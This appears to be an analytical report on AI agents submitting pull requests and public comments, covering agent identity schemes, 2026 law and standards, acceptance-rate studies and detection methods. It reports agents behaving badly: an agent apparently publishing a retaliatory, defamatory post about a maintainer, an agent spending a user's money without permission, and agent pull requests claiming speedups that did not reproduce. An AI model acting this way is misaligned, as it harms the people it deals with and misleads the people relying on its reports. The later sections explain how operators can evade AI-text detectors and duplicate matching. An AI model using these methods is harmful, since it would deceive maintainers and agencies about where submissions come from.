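**Labeled accounts** are the simplest option. The operator registers a separate account for the agent, marks it as automated and names an owner, and the platform shows the label beside everything the account posts. The label proves that somebody declared the account to be a bot. It does not prove that unlabeled accounts belong to people or, unless the platform has checked, that the named owner exists. The crabby-rathbun account was fairly open about being an agent but did not identify its owner. Labels reduce privacy little if the owner may use a pseudonym, but a pseudonym is less help to someone the agent has harmed.

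**Signed identifiers** make it hard for one agent to pass as another. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* compares them to a police badge that anyone can check against a database. The leading scheme, Web Bot Auth, works roughly like this:

1. The operator creates a pair of matching cryptographic keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at a web address.
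2. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request it sends to a website, with a time limit so that nobody can reuse the signature later.
3. The website fetches the published key and checks that it matches the signature.
4. The website decides how to treat the request, using whatever it knows about the holder of that key.

A valid signature proves that the request came from someone with the secret key. Anyone can create a key, so the signature doesn't establish the signer's legal name or good intentions. The "operator" in this scheme is often the company that runs the agent service, but a maintainer may need to find the customer who gave the instruction. On a code host, the host receives the signed request and maintainers see only the resulting pull request, so the signature would help them only if the host passed the information on. Signing with the same key everywhere also creates a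 privacy risk, because websites can combine their records of the agent's activity.

A registry can identify who is behind an agent. AI Frontiers, a newsletter on AI policy, describes a system of agent IDs that would link an agent's actions to registered records. It cites a breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which investigators eventually traced the agents to OpenAI. It warns that other agents could be much harder to trace and that the people they harm would have no recourse.

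**Delegated credentials** record what an operator has allowed an agent to do. The operator logs in to a platform and approves a list of permissions, such as opening pull requests in two named projects. The platform then issues the agent a token, a temporary pass limited to those permissions. The agent presents the token with each action, and the operator can cancel the token at any time. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to use your account" screens, already works this way. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes the aim as tracing an action to the agent's identity and then to the human authority that delegated the permission.

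A token is thus evidence that an operator authorized the agent to act, but not that the operator approved a particular comment or that the project agreed to accept it. The token also has to be issued from a real person's account. MJ Rathbun had its own accounts, so a token issued from one of them would have led back to the agent rather than its operator. Tokens also reduce privacy, because they create a detailed log of what each operator delegated, which the platform or a court could later search.

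**Proof of personhood** is meant to show that a human is behind an account without revealing which human. An issuer checks each applicant once, perhaps by examining an identity document or scanning an iris, and gives each person a single credential. When the person joins a website, their device produces a mathematical proof that they hold a valid credential. The proof contains no name, and in the stricter designs it yields a different pseudonym at each site, so sites can't use the pseudonyms to link a person's accounts. A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given site, which makes a ban hard to evade.

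Such a credential would have helped matplotlib bar a repeat offender, but it would not have shown who wrote the pull request, because a person can sell a credential or hand it to an agent. Because it protects the holder's privacy, it also gives an injured party no one to sue. People have to trust the issuer with documents or biometric data, and those who lack documents or refuse a scan lose access.

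All four work best on operators who are willing to be found. A platform could catch the others only by turning away every account without credentials, including those of people who use pseudonyms because of an employer, a government or a stalker. Open-source projects would lose a lot by doing this, because they have long accepted good patches from people known only by a username.

A better arrangement would require operators who want their agents admitted, but not human contributors, to prove their identity to the platform. The platform would keep that identity confidential and give maintainers a stable pseudonym and a working contact address. Maintainers could then question, warn or bar the operator without learning a name, and a court could order disclosure in a serious case. Operators who disguise their agents as people would escape this system, so projects would still need other ways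 to spot them.

### The state of standards in 2026

On February 5, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project that would adapt existing standards such as OAuth to agents, but sets no standard itself. NIST (2026) invited comments until April 2 on how to identify agents, authorize them and audit their actions, and on non-repudiation, which means having records good enough that a party can't plausibly deny an action later.

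NIST's draft paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the program entry for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a November 10 conference session on NIST's next steps. So NIST was still working out what to do with the comments nine months after the draft. The center that produced the draft works on businesses' cybersecurity problems. A business can require credentials from the agents it deploys, but a volunteer project can't require them from agents that strangers run at home.

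Web Bot Auth is further along. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on it in 2025, and some companies already use it.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, released as a discussion draft on June 29, aims to let independent agents act for consumers on large platforms (Goodman 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation*). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the bill, S. 5051, would have NIST identify open protocols for delegating and revoking consent and for verifying an agent's identity, registration and actions, or develop them where none exist. The bill is not law. Because it concerns consumers and platforms, a maintainer would benefit only if code hosts adopted the same protocols.

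### What the law already settles

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it. US agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it. An operator therefore can't escape responsibility by blaming the agent. A California statute in force since January 2026 explicitly bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

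Platform terms are contracts, and they also make the operator responsible. GitHub's terms have long required a human to create each account. They allow a "machine account" for automated tasks if a person sets it up, accepts the terms and takes responsibility for what it does. GitHub can suspend an account that breaks these terms. A maintainer can report the breach but usually can't sue over it, because the contract is between GitHub and the account holder.

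Impersonation laws generally cover real people, not invented personas. California, for example, makes it a crime to credibly impersonate an actual person online, without their consent, in order to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone. The name MJ Rathbun seems to refer to Mary Jane Rathbun, a zoologist who specialized in crustaceans and died in 1943, and it is unlikely to have deceived anyone. An operator who has an agent file petitions in the names of living people without their consent faces much more legal risk.

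It is a federal crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to a US agency, meaning one that could influence a decision. An operator who tells an agent to submit invented personal testimony to a rulemaking docket risks prosecution, and using software to write it is no defence. An honest opinion is not a false statement merely because an agent wrote it.

Legal duties to disclose AI use are narrow. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election, and a pull request does neither. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Act's separate duties for those who use AI systems do not cover personal,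 non-professional use, which probably includes a hobbyist's experiment.

GitHub, which hosted the agent's blog, has strong legal protection in the United States because federal law generally bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post.

### What is still argued

The hardest open question in a case like Shambaugh's is how much care an operator owes to strangers. He calls the post defamatory, but no court has ruled on it. In US defamation law, a private person must generally show a false statement of fact and at least negligence by the person responsible. Calling someone insecure is probably opinion, but an invented detail about their conduct may be a statement of fact. It is untested whether letting an agent publish unread posts about named people is negligent. There is a strong case that it is, since someone reading the post could have caught the problem in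 five minutes. An operator would answer that nobody had seen an agent retaliate like this before. That was plausible in February 2026, but it becomes less so with each reported incident.

Suing the model's developer would be harder because the operator used several models, and it isn't publicly known which one wrote the attack. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, argues that courts will have to settle which AI did what before they can hold anyone accountable. It distinguishes "thin" identification, which links an action to a human, from "thick" identification, which tells one AI agent from another over time. Thick identification is difficult when an agent changes models and rewrites its own instructions, but a maintainer nearly always needs only the thin kind.

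Lawyers can also dispute whether the European disclosure duty covers pull requests. A maintainer who exchanges comments with an agent is clearly interacting with it. But a provider might argue that its model was only one component, and that the OpenClaw user who assembled the agent decided where it would post.

Reformers disagree about how to assign liability. Kolt (2026), in the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, treats agents as a new form of the old problem of supervising someone who acts on your behalf. Kolt doubts that the usual methods of monitoring and enforcement will work well on them, and calls for rules that make agents visible and assign liability. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) sorts the policy options by their relationship to liability, and mentions a report that OpenAI's agent Operator spent a user's money without permission.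 That user knew which company to complain to, but Shambaugh had no contract with anyone involved. He wants laws on agent identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, with platforms obliged to enforce them. Davis Wright Tremaine lists liability for unauthorized or mistaken acts among the questions that S. 5051 leaves open.

Liability will never come up for most uninvited submissions. A useless pull request takes up perhaps half an hour of a maintainer's time, courts rarely compensate strangers for lost time like that, and a lawsuit would take far longer. The maintainer needs a way to tell the operator to stop and a way to keep the same operator from returning under another name. A verified contact address and an enforceable ban would provide both without waiting for a court to decide who is liable.

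## What the data from open-source projects show

Acceptance rates for AI-written pull requests vary widely between datasets, mostly because of differences in who submitted the work and who decided whether to accept it. Among pull requests that maintainers flagged as AI slop, fewer than 1% were merged. Among those marked as the work of a known coding agent, well over half were merged, and in one sample from 2026 more than 90% were.

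### Pull requests that maintainers flagged

Raskin and colleagues at the University of Namur searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop. Maintainers often rename such requests, so the team looked for titles containing "slop", "ai junk" or "ai spam", and for labels such as "ai-spam" and "rejected ai". They found 1,959 matches and discarded 173 false positives, some from projects where "slop" meant something else. That left 1,786 pull requests in 76 repositories, dating from July 2024 to July 2026.

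Flagged pull requests were rare until autumn 2025. Maintainers flagged 13 of the pull requests opened in September 2025, 50 from October and 62 from January 2026. The number peaked at 342 in May 2026 and stayed close to that in June (327) and July (335). Part of the rise may come from the spread of the term "slop", since maintainers could only use it as a label once it had caught on.

Of the 1,786 flagged pull requests, maintainers or others closed 97.9% without merging them, typically within about six hours, and only 11 were merged. The study's design nearly guarantees this result, because a maintainer who calls something slop will rarely merge it, so the figure is not a failure rate for AI-written work in general. The flagged requests were not unusually large. The typical one changed two files and 37 lines, and a study of 166,884 pull requests from before AI coding tools also found a median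 of two files.

Contributors disclosed AI use at the outset in 13.9% of requests, and only after a maintainer asked in another 1.6%. They protested in 4.1%, by questioning the decision, denying that they had used AI, asking the maintainers to reopen the request, or lashing out. A public fight like the one at matplotlib is therefore unusual. The 1,786 requests came from 1,074 accounts, most of which sent only one, though one account sent 52.

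The team also recorded the reasons that maintainers gave for flagging or closing each request, and one request could have several. These were the most common:

| Maintainer's reason | All repositories | Without the two largest sources |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Changes made no sense | 122 | 99 |
| Looked AI-generated | 117 | 79 |
| Changes had no value | 92 | 73 |
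| Broke other contribution rules | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicate of an open request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
| Did not fix the problem | 64 | 56 |

The paper describes unexplained closures as the majority, but the 439 it counts are only about a quarter of the total. An operator could have checked for several of the other problems before sending, such as duplicates, missing tests and violations of the project's rules. "Looked AI-generated" is weaker evidence, since a maintainer can mistake a beginner's clumsy work for a machine's.

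The two largest sources are transformers, Hugging Face's library for running AI models, with 454 flagged requests, and click, a Python toolkit for command-line programs, with 291. Together they supply about 42% of the data, while half of the 76 repositories had fewer than five flagged requests each. The requests came from 298 different accounts at transformers and 256 at click, so a few busy spammers can't explain the high counts. Both projects are popular, and their maintainers label systematically. Click also forbids AI-written contributions, so its maintainers can reject a request for its origin alone. The monthly totals therefore depend heavily on the habits of these two groups of maintainers, who also account for 339 of the 439 unexplained closures.

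Raskin and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound. It leaves out requests of the same kind that maintainers closed with a different label or no label. It also leaves out deleted requests, and seven disappeared from GitHub after the team collected the data but before it analyzed them. The other 9,924 repositories may therefore also have the problem.

### Pull requests from known coding agents

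Most other studies draw on AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests from commercial coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code. Its size is the best public indication of how many pull requests these agents submit across GitHub. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early release held 932,791 pull requests and that a version with data up to October 24, 2025 held 2.7 million. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) puts the total at 7,685,281 by March 31, 2026, an increase of about five million in just over five months.

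Many researchers use only the AIDev pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) sorts 33,596 of these pull requests by task, using data up to August 1, 2025. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) uses the same agent pull requests, from December 2024 to July 2025, and adds 4,027 that people wrote in some of the same repositories. It also checks whether changes were reverted, or undone, within 90 days of being merged. The table combines the two papers' results, and the overall rates are calculated from Kraishan's counts.

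| Author | Merged, all tasks | Documentation | New features | Bug fixes | Reverted after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 92% | 81% | 82% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65% | 74% | 60% | 68% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 75% | 57% | 57% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 71% | 54% | 43% | 14.5% |
| Copilot | 43% | 61% | 38% | 42% | 12.5% |
| People | 76% | – | – | – | 11.5% |

Every agent did better on documentation than on features or bug fixes. Only Codex and Devin had revert rates that differed from people's by more than chance would explain, one higher and one lower. The revert figures are rough because Kraishan looked for commits with revert-style messages that touched the file each pull request had changed most. This method can count reverts of unrelated changes to the same file, and it misses code that somebody rewrote without a revert-style message.

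Kraishan also searched the added code for patterns that often signal security problems, such as passwords written into the source. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, but its pull requests were about eight times as long as the others. On these measures, then, the agent code that maintainers accepted in 2025 was roughly as sound as human code. This may be because agents wrote simple, conventional code or because the people directing them chose easy tasks, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

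These results are now dated, and the table is a poor guide for a maintainer deciding which agent to trust today. Claude Code supplied only 459 of the 33,596 pull requests in those studies, but about a fifth of the whole AIDev dataset by March 2026. Hua counts eight upgrades to its main models between February and September 2026.

### Speedups that did not hold up

A merge shows that somebody accepted a change, but the change may still not work. Qi and colleagues tested this on 1,262 pull requests, dated up to October 2025, in which agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. The matplotlib agent's pull request was of this type.

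Of the 1,105 closed pull requests, 57% were merged. The acceptance rate was 64% in the repositories with the fewest stars and 44% in those with the most. The pattern varied by agent, though. Copilot's rate fell with repository size, Codex's hardly changed, and Devin's rose.

The team picked 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measured improvement and could run 23 of them. They used an AI agent to run the old and new code on the same task, three times each, and counted a claim as reproduced if the gain was at least half of that reported in the description. Six claims were reproduced, four fixes gave a smaller gain, and 13 failed, mostly because the new code was slower or no faster than the old. The median speedup was 2%. One change to an add-on for the 3D program Blender, meant to save time by storing results, made a benchmark run 57 times slower.

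Merged fixes did better. Of the 30 that the team ran under stricter conditions, 18 delivered a real improvement that matched any claimed figure. Three were faster but fell short of the claimed figure, and nine showed no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program behaved on inputs that its tests didn't cover.

These samples are small, and the team selected and judged the rejected and merged fixes differently, so the two success rates aren't directly comparable. For 16 of the 23 rejected fixes, the team also had to build its own test task, which may not match what the agent intended. Even so, an agent's reported measurement is weak evidence until somebody repeats it. Reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of the 480 rejection threads, and 61% of the threads gave no reason for the rejection. Devin closed 37 of its own requests with an automatic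 message about inactivity, so some of these rejections were not human decisions.

### Who sent the agents

Acceptance rates would say much more about uninvited submissions if the agents had been strangers to the projects. Mostly they were not.

The most recent evidence comes from Hua, who studied developers using Claude Code between May and July 2026. Before a new model came out in June, about two thirds of their pull requests were to repositories they owned. Another 17–19% came from apparent outsiders, whom GitHub did not list as owners, members or collaborators. Within a week, 92–93% of all pull requests were merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account.

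Even the apparent outsiders merged 94% of their successful requests themselves. Merging requires write access, so most of them were not really outsiders. They may, for example, have belonged to the organization without showing it publicly. If about 18% of requests came from apparent outsiders and someone else merged only 6% of their successful ones, then roughly 1% of all merged pull requests came from an apparent outsider and were merged by someone else. The sample covers heavy users of one product, who typically submitted more than 30 pull requests in two weeks, so the share could be higher elsewhere.

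The older data, from more popular repositories, show the same tendency less strongly. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (January 2026) found that 77.5% of agents' merged pull requests were merged by the same account that opened them, compared with 57.6% of humans'. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, operators merged their own agent's work in 306 cases, about half of all merges. Two thirds of these self-merges took place within an hour, nearly all without discussion. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying audio, merged a 19-line fix from Codex after four minutes. The fix was supposed to store data for reuse but never set a value it needed, so the program kept recalculating everything for decoded audio.

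Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from their own bot accounts, so someone else always merges them. An insider may have requested the work, even when it looks like an accepted contribution from a stranger. For example, a Devin bot submitted a faster scheduling function to the calendar company Cal.com. The pull request's description named a requester with a cal.com email address, and maintainers merged the change in just over an hour.

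*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) measures the share of review comments that were on work by a project's owners, members or collaborators. It covers pull requests from December 2024 to September 2026 that drew at least one review thread. The share was 51% for Cursor, 43% for Claude Code and 38% for Codex, but 7% for Devin and 1% for Copilot, because those two submit through bot accounts, which hide the person behind them. The figures probably understate the role of insiders, since they count comments rather than pull requests and leave out everything that an owner merged without a review.

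No study gives an exact count of the pull requests that insiders started. The 2026 data suggest that insiders started the great majority of Claude Code's pull requests, and the 2025 data suggest that they started roughly half or more of the successful performance fixes. An acceptance rate of 70% or 90% in these datasets therefore mostly measures how often developers keep their own agents' work.

Qi and colleagues found that the acceptance rate for pull requests was 77% for repository owners, 51% for people or bots with earlier merged contributions, and only 6% (three out of 48) for accounts with no association with the project. The 6% figure is probably much too low. The team collected the labels from GitHub afterwards, and a newcomer whose first request succeeds then appears as a contributor, which removes most successes from the unassociated group. The agent's track record, from the same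 study, is a better guide to how strangers fare. Acceptance was 31–37% where the same agent had little or no earlier merged work in the repository and 70% where it had the most, though the lower range includes agents that insiders were trying for the first time.

Self-merging also explains why better models made so little difference, since the merge rate can hardly respond to quality when authors approve nearly everything they produce. In June 2026 a US export control order cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, and most of its users switched to a model that scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Hua estimates that having Fable 5 raised users' merge rate by 1.4 percentage points, too little to distinguish from no effect.

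### Why the two pictures differ

These results do not conflict, because the datasets cover different work. Raskin and colleagues collected work that maintainers had condemned, while AIDev contains work that shows signs of an agent's involvement. Senders of slop rarely disclose AI use, and many of their requests probably lack the signs that would get them into AIDev. The datasets also cover different periods, as more than half of the flagged requests date from May to July 2026, after the period covered by most of the AIDev studies.

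Both can therefore be right about their own material. Maintainers usually keep what their own agents produce, but a stranger's agent may waste their time. Neither dataset shows how often agents used by careful strangers succeed. Their good work may blend in with other contributions if nobody labels it as an agent's, and only the failures get called "slop".

### Effects across whole projects

Researchers can also measure the effect of AI from a project's totals, without relying on labels. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) does this for 294 widely used repositories, with over 1.2 million pull requests from 2023 to 2025. It uses the pattern of 2023 and 2024 to forecast 2025 totals without a surge in AI use, then compares the forecast with the actual totals.

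Pull requests in 2025 were 6.8% above the forecast, or about 520 extra a week across all the repositories. The share that maintainers merged was only about 1% lower than expected. People who contributed to a repository just once are the closest proxy for strangers in these data, and their merge rate fell 18%, from roughly one in two to two in five.

The title's comparison with a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic, overstates these numbers. In this sample, one-time contributors sent only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week, and regular contributors sent the rest. At Kibana, Elastic's data-display tool, the weekly average rose from 364 to 545, and company employees could account for most of that increase. Some projects could still have received a flood of one-time contributions, even though the average rise was small.

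The study also can't show that AI caused the changes, because Afroz and colleagues did not observe who used AI, and anything else that changed open source in 2025 would also affect the gap between forecast and outcome. They removed accounts marked as bots, which excludes much of the work of agents such as Devin. The data end before the months in which flagged slop increased most.

In 2026, the Linux Foundation surveyed 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, as Zorz (2026) reports in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*. Respondents estimated that about one in four incoming pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated. For projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. Maintainers of those large projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions and named burnout as their main worry, while maintainers of smaller projects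 named code quality.

One in four is far more than the number of flagged requests would suggest, but the survey question combined "low quality" with "AI-generated", so it counts both poor patches by people and good ones by agents. The figures are also respondents' estimates, and people tend to remember the annoying cases. The respondents may come from projects that have had more trouble than most. More than four in ten projects in the survey had a formal AI policy, whereas Hora and colleagues found such policies in only about an eighth of popular repositories.

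Contributors described their own habits more favorably than maintainers did. Six in ten said they check AI-generated code line by line and test it fully before submitting it, and very few said they submit it unchecked. About one in five said they never mention using AI. People who answer a Linux Foundation survey are probably more conscientious than the average person who submits low-quality AI code, so their answers don't contradict the maintainers' complaints.

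### What nobody has measured

None of these datasets records how many submissions agents made without human review. A Claude Code signature or a bot account shows that an agent did the work, but not whether a person read it before submission. An unsupervised agent can also use an ordinary account, as the matplotlib agent did. That agent used OpenClaw, which is not among the commercial agents AIDev tracks, so the year's best-known autonomous submission would probably be missing from the main dataset.

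Researchers have tried to estimate agents' autonomy from the author and committer that software projects record for each change. The committer is the account that entered the change. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) treats a change as fully autonomous if an agent fills both roles. Those pull requests had a merge rate of about 48%, compared with 64% where an agent was the author and a person the committer, and 82% where a person was listed as both. The differences partly reflect which product people used, because some agents commit under their operator's name and would count as human even if nobody was supervising them.

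Evidence on reviews is also inconclusive. Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran found that 90.6% of agents' pull requests in the 2025 data had no review comments. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible feedback or corrections from reviewers in 79.1% of 364 merged requests. But a person can read a change carefully and leave no comment. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that only about a quarter of agents' pull requests involved any human besides the author, and notes that the meaning of this finding depends on who counts as the author. If it is the operator, nobody independent checked most of the work, but if it is the agent, the operator who approves its work is an independent reviewer.

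Researchers also haven't matched large numbers of agent submissions to the rules of the projects that received them. This would show how many agents submitted to projects that ban them, how many submitted to projects with no policy on them, and whether publishing a ban reduces agent submissions. Project policies and pull requests are both public, so this gap would be easier to fill than the one about human review.

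The amount of time maintainers spend on flagged pull requests is also uncertain. A typical one stayed open for six hours, but that was mostly waiting time, and the maintainer who closed it may have spent thirty seconds on it or an hour.

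## How institutions tell agent submissions from human ones

To judge whether an agent sent something, a maintainer or official has only the submission, the account it came from, and whatever the sender says when asked. This evidence bears on three separate questions, and almost any combination of answers is possible.

| Imagined submission | Did AI write the words? | Did an agent act alone? | Does a real person agree with it? |
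|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer drafts a comment with a chatbot, corrects it and files it | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent finds a bug and reports it while its operator is asleep | Yes | Yes | Nobody has read it |
| A lobbyist writes a letter and files it under the names of people who never saw it | No | No | No |
| An agent collects letters that supporters wrote themselves and files them unattended | No | Yes | Yes |

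A software project that requires human review needs to know whether an agent acted alone. An agency reading comments mostly needs to know whether the named person agrees with the comment. AI-text detectors can only help show whether AI wrote the text, but people often treat their results as answering the other two questions as well.

The evidence below runs roughly from strongest to weakest as a sign that an agent was at work.

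### Declared identity and signatures

The best evidence that a submission came from an agent is a declaration saying so. Some agents submit from accounts marked as bots, and others add a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to each commit (a saved change). Few people have a reason to claim falsely that an agent did their work, so a declaration is usually true.

The absence of a line naming an agent is much weaker evidence of who wrote a submission than its presence. Users of Claude Code can replace the line with any text, and users of Cursor can switch theirs off (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Agent or Human?*). Microsoft's Visual Studio Code changed its default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases, so whether the line appears can depend on the developer's version. Ghaleb (2026), in *AgenTag*, examined 6,618 pull requests that a research dataset had labeled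 as human and found an agent's identifier in 5% of them. That figure leaves out any agent submissions whose identifier had been removed.

An agent's signature doesn't show whether a person checked the work, so maintainers who treat it as proof that the agent worked unsupervised penalize careful people who disclose that they used one. Cryptographic agent identifiers are harder to forge, but operators can leave them out too.

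### Timing, volume and account history

Agents can work faster and longer than people, as the matplotlib agent did. Several accounts that submit at regular intervals or at the same time may have a single operator.

An operator can hide a burst of submissions by adding delays, setting a daily limit or spreading the work over more accounts. People also submit in bursts. When an advocacy group emails its members, thousands may comment the same evening, and a programming class may send its first patches in the same week. A burst is therefore better evidence of coordination than of automation. Horikawa and colleagues left dates and times out of their detector, so their results don't show how much timing would help.

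Account history is a related clue, including how many forks, or copies of projects, an account has made. An agent that submits to many projects may fork dozens in a day, often from an account its operator has just created. Raskin and colleagues found a bot at Hugging Face's transformers project that flags new GitHub accounts and unusually high numbers of forks within 24 hours. In their sample, the bot cited the submitter's profile in 12 cases.

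An agent escapes these checks if its operator lends it a ten-year-old account, or if it forks only a few projects a day. The checks wrongly flag first-time contributors, people who opened a separate account for privacy, and students who fork a set of projects for a course. They can't distinguish an agent from an eager beginner, because both have new accounts and no record.

### Failure to answer questions

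A maintainer can ask why a change takes one approach when a simpler one was available. Someone who understands the work can usually explain, so silence or an answer that misses the point suggests that nobody behind the submission understands it.

Asking submitters questions has become a weaker test because agents answer fluently and people paste in agents' answers. Requests for visual evidence have the same problem. A bot at refined-github, a browser add-on, asks contributors who are human and have tested their change to include a screenshot, video or animation, but an agent that controls a browser can also take a screenshot. The request may still be worthwhile because it gives the maintainer some evidence that the change works.

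People also fail to reply for innocent reasons. A volunteer may have moved on if the maintainers' first question comes six weeks after the patch, and someone who writes English slowly may give up. But a project that needs a person to maintain the code has a reason to close a pull request when its author doesn't reply, whoever sent it. Raskin and colleagues recorded 20 cases in which maintainers gave an unresponsive author as a reason.

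### Near-duplicate text

Copied text is easy to find in a small docket but harder in a large one, where comparing every comment with every other takes too long. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments on federal rules, or nearly 900 trillion pairs. They grouped the comments with MinHash, which replaces each text with a short list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists.

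Take three invented comments:

- A: "Please reject this rule because it will raise costs for small farms."
- B: "Please reject this rule because it will raise costs for family farms."
- C: "Small farms cannot absorb the added expense, so I urge you to withdraw the proposal."

The software first breaks each comment into overlapping word pairs, such as "please reject", "reject this" and "this rule", ignoring capitals and punctuation. Comments A and B have 11 pairs each and share nine. Together they contain 13 different pairs, so their similarity is 9/13, or 69%.

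MinHash estimates that figure without comparing the full texts:

1. A formula assigns every possible word pair a fixed but random-looking number.
2. For each comment, the software keeps only the lowest number among its pairs.
3. It repeats this with, say, 100 different formulas, so each comment ends up with a list of 100 numbers.
4. It counts how many positions in two lists match.

The match rate estimates the similarity because each of the 13 pairs is equally likely to have the lowest number. A and B keep the same number if that pair is in both comments, like "this rule", and different numbers if it is in only one, like "small farms" in A. Nine of the 13 pairs are in both, so the lists should agree in about 69 of 100 positions. The software can then sort comments into bins by parts of their lists and compare only those in the same bin.

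C makes the same argument as A, as an AI rewrite might. C has 14 word pairs and shares only "small farms" with A, so the two have one pair in common out of 24 different pairs, a similarity of 4%. An agency that lowered its threshold enough to flag C would also flag unrelated comments that mention small farms. A campaign can therefore defeat the method by having an AI model reword its letter for each sender. Software that compares meaning could match A with C, but it would also group people who had reached the same opinion independently.

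Even when MinHash works, the common source it finds may be entirely human. In the mass campaigns that Spangher and colleagues describe, an organization hands out a template and many individuals, who may sincerely agree with every word, submit it with few or no changes. In software, two strangers can write the same one-line fix because there is only one sensible way to do it.

### Writing style

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that these frequent users can accurately recognize AI prose. Others do much worse. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite several studies in which readers were right 50–55% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

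In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) asked five admissions officers to each rate up to 100 essays on how likely AI was to have written them. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. A commercial detector determined which essays counted as AI-written, so the test measured how far the officers agreed with the detector.

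In code submissions, the clues that an agent was involved are mostly in the text around the code. Horikawa and colleagues hid the signatures on commits from 1,226 repositories and trained software to tell agents' commits from people's. The software relied mainly on length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with ten for a human one. When the team compared commits of similar size from the same repository and month, its main detector did little better than chance on Claude Code commits.

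An operator can evade detection based on message length by telling the agent to write short messages, and a person who documents changes thoroughly looks like an agent. People's messages have also become longer since AI assistants arrived. Detectors can also fail on agents they weren't trained on. A word-based detector trained without Claude Code's commits could barely distinguish them from human ones.

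Suspicions based on a submission's style can be impossible to settle. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI only to autocomplete code. The commits had no agent signature, and the public evidence doesn't show who was right.

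### What a detector measures

AI-text detectors come in two main types. One type uses a language model to calculate how predictable each word is from the words before it, then averages the results. AI text tends to be more predictable than human text. Binoculars, a free detector of this type, compares scores from two models. The other type is a classifier trained on many labeled examples of human and AI writing. Pangram, a commercial classifier, divides a document into sections, classifies each one and reports what fraction looks AI-generated.

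AI-text detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. A lower threshold catches more AI text but falsely flags more people. The result can't be checked the way a plagiarism report can, because a detector can't produce the source of a suspicious passage, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out.

A detector comes last in this order because even a perfect one would show only who wrote the words. The best detectors now judge that better than most readers do. Indicator, a publication that tested one itself, cites a well-known 2023 paper that examined 14 tools and found them "neither accurate nor reliable". That finding is out of date for the leading commercial products.

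The research group Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three AI-text detectors. It used 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022, and AI passages from three leading models. The models wrote some of the AI passages from a basic prompt. For the rest, they read five passages by a real author and imitated the style. All were about 500 words long.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed, basic prompt | AI passages missed, imitated style |
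|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% |

Imitating a scientist's style evaded detection best, and each detector missed at least 24% of those passages. This matters for technical comments and standards proposals because they resemble scientific prose. An operator who wants to evade detection needs only a few samples of someone's writing to imitate.

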